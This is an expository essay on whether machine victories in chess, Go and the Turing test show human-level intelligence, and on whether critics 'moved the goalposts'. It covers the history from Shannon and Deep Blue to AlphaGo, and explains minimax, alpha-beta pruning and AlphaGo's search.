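# Tests of When Machines Match Human Intelligence, and the Charge of Moving the Goalposts

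## What a test of human-level intelligence claims, and what the goalposts charge says

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explained how to make an electronic computer play a respectable game of chess, which no computer could do at the time. Most of his reasons for choosing chess were practical. For instance, the rules and the goal are exact, and the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless. He also chose it because people generally held that skilful chess requires thinking. If a machine played it well, they would have to either admit that thinking can be mechanised or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

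People have faced that choice many times since. They have proposed chess, Go, conversation, common-sense puzzles and learning unfamiliar games as tests of human-level intelligence, and machines have passed most of them. After each pass, some observers concluded that the test had been a poor one. Others accused them of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success after someone has met it.

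The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, counts Shannon among the many who took mastery of chess as a sign of general intelligence. Shannon's wording is more guarded, since he reports what people generally believe. In *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), a popular version of the paper, he made a narrower claim, that a match against a human opponent would give a clear measure of the machine's ability "in this type of reasoning". He held that the machine thinks if thinking is a matter of outward actions rather than inner method. His dilemma doesn't make it dishonest to restrict the concept of thinking, since people may have been wrong about what chess takes.

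### Milestone tests, benchmarks and AGI

Chess served in this argument as a milestone test, a game or task that someone proposes in advance as a sign that machines have reached human-level intelligence. Researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for the more modest purpose of comparing systems with each other or with people. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguishes benchmarks from matches against an opponent, such as chess games, and from tests that rely on human judges. The best-known test with judges is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to say which is which.

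The usual benchmark score is an average. Hernández-Orallo writes it as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where π is the system, M the set of tasks, and the sum runs over every task μ in M. R is the system's result on a task, E takes the expected value of that result (a system may do better on one attempt than on the next), and p(μ) is the weight of the task. Somebody chose the tasks and somebody chose the weights. The formula contains no term for anything outside M, so any conclusion about a system's wider abilities needs a further argument.

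Readers often take a strong benchmark score as evidence of broader capabilities, because nobody can test a system on every input it might meet. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies for performance in the world. The same paper points out that a benchmark also makes performance an explicit target for developers to optimise. Scores then climb until the best systems are so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation.

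*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a hostile account of AI evaluation, describes labs competing until established benchmarks become too easy, after which researchers build new ones, sometimes to prove "human-like" capabilities. The hostility is partly deserved when a benchmark's name suggests more than the benchmark tests. But the makers of the paper's own example, a set of expert-written questions called *Humanity's Last Exam*, make a fairly narrow claim: high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions" and up-to-date scientific knowledge. Replacing such a benchmark once systems saturate it is ordinary maintenance. The charge of moving the goalposts can apply only if someone had said that a top score would amount to human-level intelligence.

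"Human-level" means matching people, but doesn't specify which people or at which tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, and it caught on in the following decade. Definitions differ a good deal. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs puzzle tests for machines, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not met before. A system that learned a great many jobs through enormous amounts of practice could meet OpenAI's definition and still do badly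 by Chollet's.

The wording can have financial consequences. Microsoft holds certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes from cases like these that AGI is a contested concept in the philosopher W. B. Gallie's sense, meaning that rival parties know the term is in dispute and use the dispute to their own advantage. The expert surveys cited there illustrate how much forecasts depend on phrasing, even when two descriptions look nearly equivalent. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, but experts give even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116, 69 years later.

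Some researchers go further and deny that there is any threshold to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out their objection that abilities develop unevenly, so a system may write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning, and that there is no agreed way to combine the two into an overall measure. If they are right, no single milestone test could mark the arrival of AGI, though it would still make sense to ask when a machine will do a particular task.

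### Sufficient, necessary, or evidence

Anyone who proposes a milestone test makes a claim about what passing would mean, but usually leaves that claim vague. The claim could be that passing is sufficient for intelligence, necessary for it, or evidence of it.

Turing's test is the standard example of the sufficiency claim. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing held that a machine that does well in the conversation game can think, but that a machine that does badly may still be able to think. Shannon's premise has the same form, because if skilful chess requires thinking, then playing chess skilfully is enough to show thinking.

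One imaginable exception refutes a sufficiency claim, taken strictly. The philosopher Ned Block supplied one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* calls Blockhead. Blockhead is a creature that behaves exactly like a person because it looks up a stored response to every possible input at every stage of its life. If Blockhead is possible and has no intelligence, then no test of behaviour can guarantee intelligence.

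Defenders can make a weaker claim, that passing is sufficient for intelligence given how the physical world is. The encyclopedia cites a calculation by Drew McDermott that a look-up table for 50 exchanges of conversation would need about 10 to the power of 22,278 nodes, and nothing of that size could exist. Ruling out such a table supports the weaker claim, but it does not rule out every other way of producing the behaviour without intelligence.

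Most philosophers think the strict claim has failed. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2008) contrasts this view with an equally strong conviction that if a machine really did pass a full-fledged Turing test, refusing to call it intelligent would be a sign of "nothing but our orneriness". Much of the anger in the goalposts dispute seems to come from this conviction.

Chollet's standard for AGI is a clear example of the necessity claim. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a yearly competition built around his puzzles, repeats the standard as he stated it in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, a system that fails one such task is not yet AGI. Passing one isn't enough to show that a system is AGI, because it may still fail others.

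A claim that passing a test is necessary for intelligence can exclude things that are intelligent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, an intelligent creature might fail the Turing test because it does not share the human way of life or because it refuses to play games of pretence.

The evidence claim, which is weaker than either of the other two, is that a pass should raise one's confidence that the machine is intelligent, by an amount that depends on the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Turing's own proposal works this way, since he framed his prediction in terms of an average judge's chance of guessing right after five minutes. Passing one short game against inexpert judges should raise confidence a little. Passing many long games against skilled judges should raise it a lot, and a later run of failures could lower it again. The size of the change depends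 on how much more probable a pass is if the machine has general intelligence than if it lacks it, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Turing never said how large he thought this ratio was, and hardly anyone who has proposed a milestone test has done so either.

The goalposts charge is strongest against the claim that passing a test is sufficient for intelligence. Someone who said that any machine able to do X must be intelligent, and then sees a machine do X, has to call that machine intelligent or withdraw the claim. Withdrawing it may be wise, but critics can fairly call that a retreat.

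Suppose instead that a person made only a necessity claim, that no machine would be at the human level until it could beat the world chess champion. If she asked for more after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, she did not contradict herself. Under a necessity claim, the enthusiast is the one tempted to move the goalposts, by naming a condition, watching machines fail to meet it and then deciding that it never mattered.

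When a test is treated as evidence of human-level intelligence, moving the goalposts is a matter of degree. It means saying beforehand that a pass would count for a lot, then giving it no weight afterwards. Critics will find this hard to prove because few people write down in advance how much a result would change their minds.

### What has to be true for the charge to stick

The charge of moving the goalposts is that certain people set or accepted a standard, that a machine met it, and that the same people then replaced the standard. Each part is a historical claim that could turn out to be false.

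The charge of moving the goalposts holds only if the record shows what the standard was, what its proposer claimed for it, and that the machine met it on the stated terms. Whether a machine has met the standard can itself be disputed. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in an entry whose latest example is ChatGPT-4, maintains that no reported test has followed the parameters Turing specified. A person who accepts the encyclopedia's view and still withholds the word "intelligent" has not yet moved the goalposts.

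Above all, the charge requires that the same people set both bars, and accusers most often skip this condition. The Scientific American article is typical. It says that each time AI surpasses the bar, "we raise it", but it never identifies a person who set one bar and then another. Suppose one researcher names chess as the test in 1960, and another, who never thought much of chess, names Go in 1997. A newspaper reader sees the bar go up, though neither researcher has changed position.

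The article opens with the writer's friend arguing that most people in 1995, shown today's systems, would have called them humanlike. That may well be true, but the friend is guessing at people's first reactions rather than citing anything they had committed to.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, could be wrongly accused of moving the goalposts. In 1995 he urged Hugh Loebner, who sponsored an annual contest for conversation programs based on the Turing test, to "revoke his stupid prize". According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Minsky and his fellow pioneer John McCarthy had never considered running practical Turing tests, and had taken Turing's proposal as a definition of the problem they meant to work on. So when Minsky dismissed the contest, he was not going back on an earlier claim about what winning it would prove.

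The pattern would be worth knowing about even if every individual were innocent of moving the goalposts. If a field keeps endorsing tests and keeps being disappointed by what a pass amounts to, its members are probably poor judges of which tasks need general intelligence. That is a reason to trust the next proposed test less, though it doesn't show that anyone acted in bad faith.

### The AI effect

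Part of the difficulty comes from how the field defined its work. Minsky described AI as the science of making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by" humans, a wording that Hernández-Orallo takes as the best description of most AI research. This definition concerns what a task demands of a person, but a machine may reach the answer in a different way. A pocket calculator, for example, does long multiplication without the thought a child needs. Hernández-Orallo describes an anomaly in which AI systems solve the tasks "without featuring intelligence" and people then often stop regarding them as AI problems.

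The tendency to stop regarding a task as requiring intelligence once a machine can do it is called the "AI effect". Its best-known description is in *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's history of the field. She called it an odd paradox that each success is absorbed into another domain and stops counting as evidence of intelligence, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they have not solved. In a short piece for the website Edge, McCorduck identified the central issue as "the social, not scientific, definition of 'thinking'".

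The charge of moving the goalposts is usually summed up as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", a misquotation of the computer scientist Larry Tesler. The *CV* on his website dates the remark to about 1970 and gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Tesler was talking about intelligence itself, not the name of a research field. His remark was about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique possession of intelligence, and who therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has given much the same explanation, that people redefine real intelligence so that only humans have it.

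In an older account, the observer who stops calling a program intelligent has learned something about it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) recovers a 1962 article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", by Joseph Weizenbaum, who later wrote the chatbot ELIZA. Weizenbaum imagined an observer who at first finds a program's behaviour intelligent and eventually calls it "merely mechanical". He wrote that the programmer sets out to fool people for a while, and that one could measure the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on.

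In 1948, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and held that whether a machine thinks depends as much on the people judging it as on the machine. If so, a change in the judges could change the right answer even if the machine stayed the same.

McCorduck and Tesler reported what they had seen around them, and neither measured how common the tendency is or what causes it. Either wounded pride or a better understanding of the program could lead an observer to think less of chess once a machine has won. Telling these causes apart requires experiments that vary what observers know about the machine or how much they feel they have to lose.

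## Chess and Go as milestones: what was predicted and what happened

Like chess, the games of checkers, Nim and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, and AI researchers tried all three early on. Ensmenger attributes the success of chess in AI research mainly to the culture that had grown up around the game. Players had long recorded their games in a standard notation, so researchers had many openings, endgame puzzles and master games for testing a program. Tournaments already had rules for settling disputes. Chess federations also rated players on a numerical scale. People working on language or automated proof had no similar measure, but a chess programmer could use ratings to show how much a program had improved in a year.

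Chess also had prestige, at least in the West, where people saw it as the pinnacle of intellectual activity, according to the Computer History Museum. Many of the mathematicians who worked on computer chess were keen amateur players. Few people outside Asia played Go.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, made the strongest claim for chess as a sign of intelligence. In a 1958 paper they said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger finds that the same paper also required the machine to choose good moves for the right reasons, by simulating human thought, so a program that won in some other way would not have met the 1958 standard. People who quote the sentence often leave out this condition.

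The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod made a more modest case for chess. In 1965, when he had to justify using expensive computer time for correspondence chess at a Soviet physics institute, he called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists learned much of what they know about heredity from this fruit fly because it is simple and easy to breed. Ensmenger admits that Kronrod's exact meaning is unclear, but the comparison makes chess a research tool rather than a goal. It could be a good tool even if the first champion program had no general intelligence. Simon used both arguments, and his 1973 paper with William Chase was the first to print the fruit-fly comparison.

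### Forecasts of a computer champion

In a speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, printed two months later as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". AGIRecord, a website that collects AI forecasts, gives the full wording. A colleague whose memoir appears in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed when he heard the forecast. He knew chess well and had read about the program behind the prediction, which had never played a tournament game.

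By the deadline, machines had only just begun to play in human tournaments. In 1967 MacHack Six, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the first program to beat a person in an official tournament. AI researchers also had it play the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had mocked a chess program for losing to a ten-year-old. It beat him soundly, and the researchers advertised the result as an answer to his criticism of AI. Ensmenger calls the result irrelevant, since Dreyfus had never claimed to play well and his argument didn't depend on his skill at chess.

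Sceptics also made forecasts. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) records that he won the bet in 1978. He lost a match to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, in 1989.

Unlike the forecast and the bet, Douglas Hofstadter's prediction covered what else a champion program would be able to do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and that if invited to play, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. This is a sufficiency claim, so a program that beat everyone at chess but could do nothing else would refute it.

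Experts still disagreed in 1991, when the best machines were already playing at grandmaster level. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) presents the views of five researchers on a conference panel. Tony Marsland expected the world champion to lose an informal game to a computer within a decade and a 12-game match within 25 years. Jonathan Schaeffer thought that conventional methods would not win a match against the champion "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still easy to set up positions that a computer could not handle, and that a machine a thousand times faster would do no better. By about 1996 more people were confident. *Research Re* (2024), a thesis from that period put online much later, reports that many considered a match defeat only a matter of time.

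### Kasparov's two matches

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, first played IBM's Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game but won the match 4–2. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, an improved Deep Blue won 3½–2½, and Kasparov resigned the last game after only 19 moves. ChessBase's *Forget chess* gives his record over the two matches as four wins, three losses and five draws, which put him ahead on total points.

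Six games are weak evidence of a machine's strength, and IBM dismantled Deep Blue straight after the rematch, before it had played enough games to earn a rating. But later results make it unlikely that its win was a fluke. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov, could only draw an eight-game match against the program Fritz, under rules that heavily favoured him. For example, the programmer had to freeze the code months in advance, and Kramnik received a copy to practise against (*Do not pass Go*, Mail & Guardian, 2002).

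Marsland had been nearly right about the timing, although the match had six games rather than twelve. Simon and Newell were off by about thirty years, and even then the championship was not at stake. Schaeffer was wrong about the method as well as the date. According to the Computer History Museum, Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs from twenty years earlier and won mainly because its hardware was faster.

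In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written within days of the rematch, McDermott (1997) admitted to a similar mistake. After Kasparov's win in 1996, he had told his introductory AI class at Yale that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best human players. Deep Blue beat Kasparov fifteen months later. McDermott also noticed that many people were rushing to say Deep Blue was not intelligent.

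Hofstadter had already changed his mind by 1996. "I used to think chess required thought", he said in a newspaper article that year, and he now realised that it didn't. Ensmenger presents this remark, Hofstadter's best known, as a response to Deep Blue's victory, but in 1996 Deep Blue had won one game and lost the match. Hofstadter said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott used the same image to argue the opposite, that denying Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because its wings don't flap.

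Hofstadter comes closer than anyone else in this history to fitting the goalposts charge, since he set a standard himself and then withdrew it. But he said openly which belief he was giving up, and he had a good reason. He had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be more than a chess player. Deep Blue could nearly beat everyone and was clearly only a chess player, so he didn't need a new definition of intelligence to conclude that mastering chess didn't require broader abilities.

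Much of the grander language came from journalists and publishers. Newsweek put "The Brain's Last Stand" on a cover dated 5 May 1997, before the match was over. The jacket of a later book by the computer scientist Monty Newborn ranked the result with the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing. Deep Blue's creators did not call it intelligent. They said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would be smart enough to run out, but the machine would stay where it was.

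### What chess did to research

Chess had a mixed record as a research tool. Shannon's 1950 paper described two kinds of program. He preferred one that would examine only promising moves, as strong players do, but the one he worked out in detail used a simpler method, minimax. A minimax program builds a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the tree, and works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its best move. Only the scoring requires much knowledge of chess.

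Ensmenger's history is largely about how minimax took over. The method was easy to program and hard to break, and in 1976 one version fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. It also played better on faster computers without new ideas. Prizes and tournaments rewarded the programs that searched deepest, and after the minimax program Chess 4.0 won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

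Ensmenger concludes that the focus on winning drew effort away from more general AI research and yielded little fundamental theory. Researchers also learned little from it about human players, who, according to studies he cites, rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. John McCarthy, who had worked on chess programs, complained in 1997 that the field had acted like geneticists breeding fruit flies to race.

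Schaeffer had made much the same complaint six years earlier, so it was not just a reaction to Deep Blue. He wrote that most work on chess programs was engineering rather than science. Because speed won games, researchers did better to make part of a program 10 per cent faster than to spend years on one that could learn.

"Little theory" can be taken too far, though. David Wilkins, another member of the 1991 panel, listed several ideas that had spread from chess to the rest of AI, including better ways of searching. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* even praises chess for the feature that Ensmenger blames, which is that researchers could test any new idea by whether it made a program play better. This let them tell real progress from talk, but an idea that explained something about thinking still failed the test if it lost games.

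### When Go became the next test

The dates mostly contradict the charge that people turned to Go because chess had fallen. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had learned Go from Alan Turing when both were wartime codebreakers, compared the two games 32 years before Kasparov's defeat. In *The Mystery of Go*, Good (1965) expected a reasonable game of Go to be even harder to program than one of chess, because its principles are "more qualitative and mysterious" and depend more on judgment. An expert often can't explain to a beginner why one move is better than another. Good thought programmers could either formalise the principles of strategy or design a program that learns. He did not claim that a strong Go program would be intelligent.

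The difficulty is partly the number of possible lines of play. Ensmenger's averages for chess, 38 legal moves at each of 84 turns, give more than 10 to the power of 132. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) puts the figure for Go at 250 to the power of 150, or more than 10 to the power of 359. No computer could work through all the lines in either game, so a program has to stop early and judge who is ahead. In chess, counting the pieces is a good start. Hans Berliner, an expert on computer chess, told The New York Times in 1997 that at world-champion level the loss of a single pawn might decide 99 per cent of games. Go has no such simple count, because all the stones are alike and what matters is the territory they will eventually control.

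Shortly before a computer beat the world chess champion, a few researchers proposed Go as the successor to chess in AI research. In 1990 the preface to a book on computer chess, which survives online as *ComputerChess History*, presented Go as the field's new fruit fly. At the 1991 panel, Wilkins argued that Go was a better domain than chess. He wrote that chess was small enough for brute-force search to dominate, and he saw little left in it for AI except the psychological impact of beating the champion. He expected a successful Go program to need planning, goal-directed search and visual reasoning, and to encourage machine learning. He thought a tournament of unfamiliar games might be better still, with programs receiving the rules only at the start of the match.

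These proposals came too early to be reactions to Deep Blue's win, but they may have anticipated it. The 1990 preface says the champion's defeat was in sight. Wilkins's case is more convincing because his reason for preferring Go didn't depend on who won at chess. Before either game was won, he explained why a win at chess would mean little and what a win at Go would require.

Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, The New York Times offered Go as the next challenge and suggested that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. In a passage reproduced in Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, it quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. In 2002 the Mail & Guardian asked whether Go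 would be humanity's "final bastion". These articles do look like attempts to move the goalposts, but there is no sign that the same writers had earlier accepted chess as decisive.

Long before Deep Blue, Newell (1982) wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that people deny machines whichever mental abilities seem problematic at the time. In the 1940s they denied that machines could have purposes, and in the 1950s that machines could be intelligent. In the 1960s, once programs could solve problems, people occasionally said that machines could never really learn. Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, and he named no one who had held first one of these views and then the next.

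### AlphaGo

For decades Go programs were very weak. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes what was probably the first, from 1968, as just able to beat a beginner. In 1998 very strong players could still win after giving a program 25 to 30 handicap stones, extra stones that the weaker side places on the board before play begins. From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered more than a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. It ended its sponsorship after 2001, with the top prize unclaimed.

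Progress in Go sped up in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible games and, unlike earlier Go methods, improved as computers got faster. This history counts somewhat against Ensmenger's suggestion that Go might have led AI in a very different direction, because a field devoted to Go might have made no progress for thirty years and then found a search method of its own.

By 2012 the program Zen could beat a top professional when given a four-stone handicap, but it was still some way from beating one on equal terms. In October 2015 Zen lost a match 3–1 to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, the leading German amateur. That same month, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo privately beat the professional Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 without a handicap. AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks trained to suggest moves and judge positions. It was the first program to beat a professional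 on equal terms on a full-sized board, but DeepMind didn't announce the result until January 2016. Until then, anyone judging by the public record would have thought that computers had not caught up with the best amateurs.

AlphaGo's next opponent was Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. In *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can’t Win* (2014), he had called Go "incomparably more subtle and intellectual" than chess. He predicted that he would win the match 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost it 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, less than 19 years after The New York Times printed the hundred-year forecast. AlphaGo went on to win 60 quick games online against top professionals without a loss, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then considered the world's best player, 3–0. Lee retired in 2019 and said one reason was that AI had become impossible to beat.

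The reaction to AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol focused less on whether the game required thought than the reaction in 1997 had. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the match a landmark in AI, and the Computer History Museum treats it as evidence of the rise of neural networks. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called it China's "Sputnik moment" and argued that it led China to invest billions of dollars in AI research. All three took AlphaGo as a sign of where the technology was going, a smaller claim than The New York Times had made for Go in 1997.

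Go turned out to test a program's ability to learn, which chess had not. Good had named a learning program as one of two possible routes, and Wilkins had expected Go to encourage machine learning. AlphaGo won by learning, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules but no human games, was stronger still after 40 days. Wilkins's list of requirements was less accurate, since he had in mind a program that reasoned with explicit symbols, and AlphaGo did not judge positions that way.

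Other games lack some of the simplifications that chess and Go share. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are in ordinary English and full of wordplay. In 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit poker, in which players cannot see each other's cards. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of *StarCraft II*, a war game in which both sides act at once and see only part of the map.

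## The brute-force objection: does it matter how the answer was found?

During its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's rate at two a second. Many people gave the win little weight because of figures like these. They said Deep Blue had relied on brute-force search, which finds an answer by examining a very large number of possibilities with little selection among them. A win achieved that way may reveal more about the machine's hardware than about intelligence.

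### Searching a tree of moves

Deep Blue, like most chess programs of its time, chose moves by minimax, the method Shannon worked out in 1950. If White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, the program scores each of the nine resulting positions, with higher numbers better for White. Ensmenger describes a common scoring rule that counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, with extra points for controlling important squares.

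| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 1, 8, 2 | 1 |
| C | 6, 4, 5 | 4 |

Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so White should play C, which guarantees 4. White can't get the 8 in the table, because if White plays B, Black will choose the reply that scores 1.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. Say the program starts with A and finds that it guarantees White 3. It then turns to B, where Black's first reply scores 1. B is now worse than A whatever the other two replies score, so the program skips them. It has to score all three replies to C, which makes seven scores in total instead of nine. If the program had started with C, it would have needed only five scores, because one reply to A and one to B would have been enough to reject both moves. Programmers therefore try to make the program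 examine the strongest moves first.

The saving is much greater in larger trees. If every position offers b moves and the program looks d turns ahead, the full tree has b^d end positions. In the best case, when d is even, alpha-beta examines only 2b^(d/2) − 1 of them, which gives the five in the example. A chess position offers about 38 legal moves on average. Looking ten turns ahead, five by each player, produces about 6.3 million billion positions, and Deep Blue would have needed a year to examine them. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta would examine about 158 million, which would have taken Deep Blue less than a second.

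Real programs fall somewhere in between, because nobody knows the best order in advance. Even in the best case, Deep Blue would need more than 10⁵⁸ seconds to search to the end of an average game of 84 turns, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The program has to stop early, so it can miss a disaster one turn beyond the point where it stops. Programmers call this the horizon effect. They reduce the risk by making the program follow unsettled lines, such as a series of captures, until the position calms down.

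Deep Blue did all this on 480 custom-made chips. Ensmenger's figures for its average look-ahead range from about 12 to 18 turns. "Brute force" describes it only roughly. Chess experts had helped IBM find and repair weaknesses in its strategy, and Hans Berliner thought it "played as if it had some goals". He told Peterson (*Silicon Champions of the Game*, 1997) that something other than search depth was almost certainly responsible.

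### What McCarthy thought chess had skipped

McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997), a short review published a month after Kasparov's defeat, sets out the brute-force objection in detail and is the source of his comparison of computer chess with racing fruit flies. It begins with three things people do when they play chess: they consider only promising moves, reject a move because a similar one has failed, and divide the board into parts. McCarthy held that programs would need all three on problems harder than chess. Chess programmers had either dropped these methods or never managed them, and relied on computing power instead. This was possible because a chess position offers only about 40 moves. McCarthy concluded that beating the champion had taught the field much less than it might have.

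Forward pruning, which considers only moves that look promising, is riskier than alpha-beta pruning, which skips a move only when it can't affect the choice. Forward pruning may throw away the winning move because it looks bad, and early programs sometimes did. Around 1969 programmers gave up forward pruning and let the computer examine everything, and their programs played better.

McCarthy's example of reasoning by analogy was an early Soviet program. If a move had turned out badly in one position, the program skipped the corresponding move in a parallel position unless something had changed to favour it. Later programs lacked this method, and McCarthy wrote that they spent most of their time "rejecting the same moves millions of times apiece".

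McCarthy used the term "partitioning" for the way a person may study the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately and then consider how they interact. He asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but that the programs of 1997 would be unable to search deeply. Some arithmetic supports him. If the wider board offered four times as many moves in each position, a full search six turns deep would take 4^6, or 4,096, times as long. A player who could treat it as four ordinary boards would have little more than four times as much to think about.

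McCarthy was right about what programmers had given up, but they had a good reason. Peterson reports that some early researchers tried to imitate human play and found it extremely difficult to give the computer enough knowledge to avoid major mistakes. Berliner drew a more optimistic lesson from the same history, that "brute force is a practical way of doing things", and thought it applied far beyond chess. He judged brute force by its results, while McCarthy wanted to learn how harder problems might be solved.

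McCarthy raised his objection before the machine won, so it was not an excuse invented afterward. In an unfinished draft, *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) remarked that Deep Thought needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat. He had made the general point in 1956, when he and Shannon wrote that a definition of thinking must take into account "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses", as McDermott (2013) recalls in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

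McCarthy also proposed a replacement test, in which programs would compete in tournaments under severe limits on computation, for example one second per move on identical machines. He believed, correctly, that champion-level play was possible with far less computing than Deep Blue used. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second. By then chess programmers had brought back forward pruning in safer forms, but they had not needed partitioning.

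### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In the same review, McCarthy wrote that even computers must use forward pruning in Go because a position can offer up to 361 moves. He also called partitioning "absolutely necessary for Go" and said Go programs were weak because nobody knew how to make computers do it.

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol 19 years later, relied on two kinds of neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusts. AlphaGo's policy network takes in the board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

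To choose a move, AlphaGo ran a large number of simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step of a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result in earlier simulations, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of simulations that have already passed through the position, n is the number that went on to try this move, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.4 and 60 tries comes to about 0.57. A move with a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.3 and only 20 tries comes to about 0.59, so the next simulation follows it, even though its results so far are slightly worse. AlphaGo judged the position at the end of each line by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. After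 the last simulation it played the move it had tried most often.

This is a soft form of the forward pruning McCarthy expected. The search spends almost no time on moves with very low probabilities, but the formula never excludes them for good, because the bonus for an untried move grows with N. On move 37 of its second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human player would have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing, and professionals at first thought it was a mistake.

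McCarthy was wrong that programmers would have to solve the problem of partitioning. AlphaGo's networks evaluate the whole board at once, and nobody wrote a component that divides it into regions and combines the results. The same is true of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. But the early layers of these networks apply the same small filters to every patch of the board, so the networks may have learned something like partitioning, in which case McCarthy was right that Go requires it.

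The charge of brute force doesn't fit AlphaGo and AlphaZero well. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match with Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

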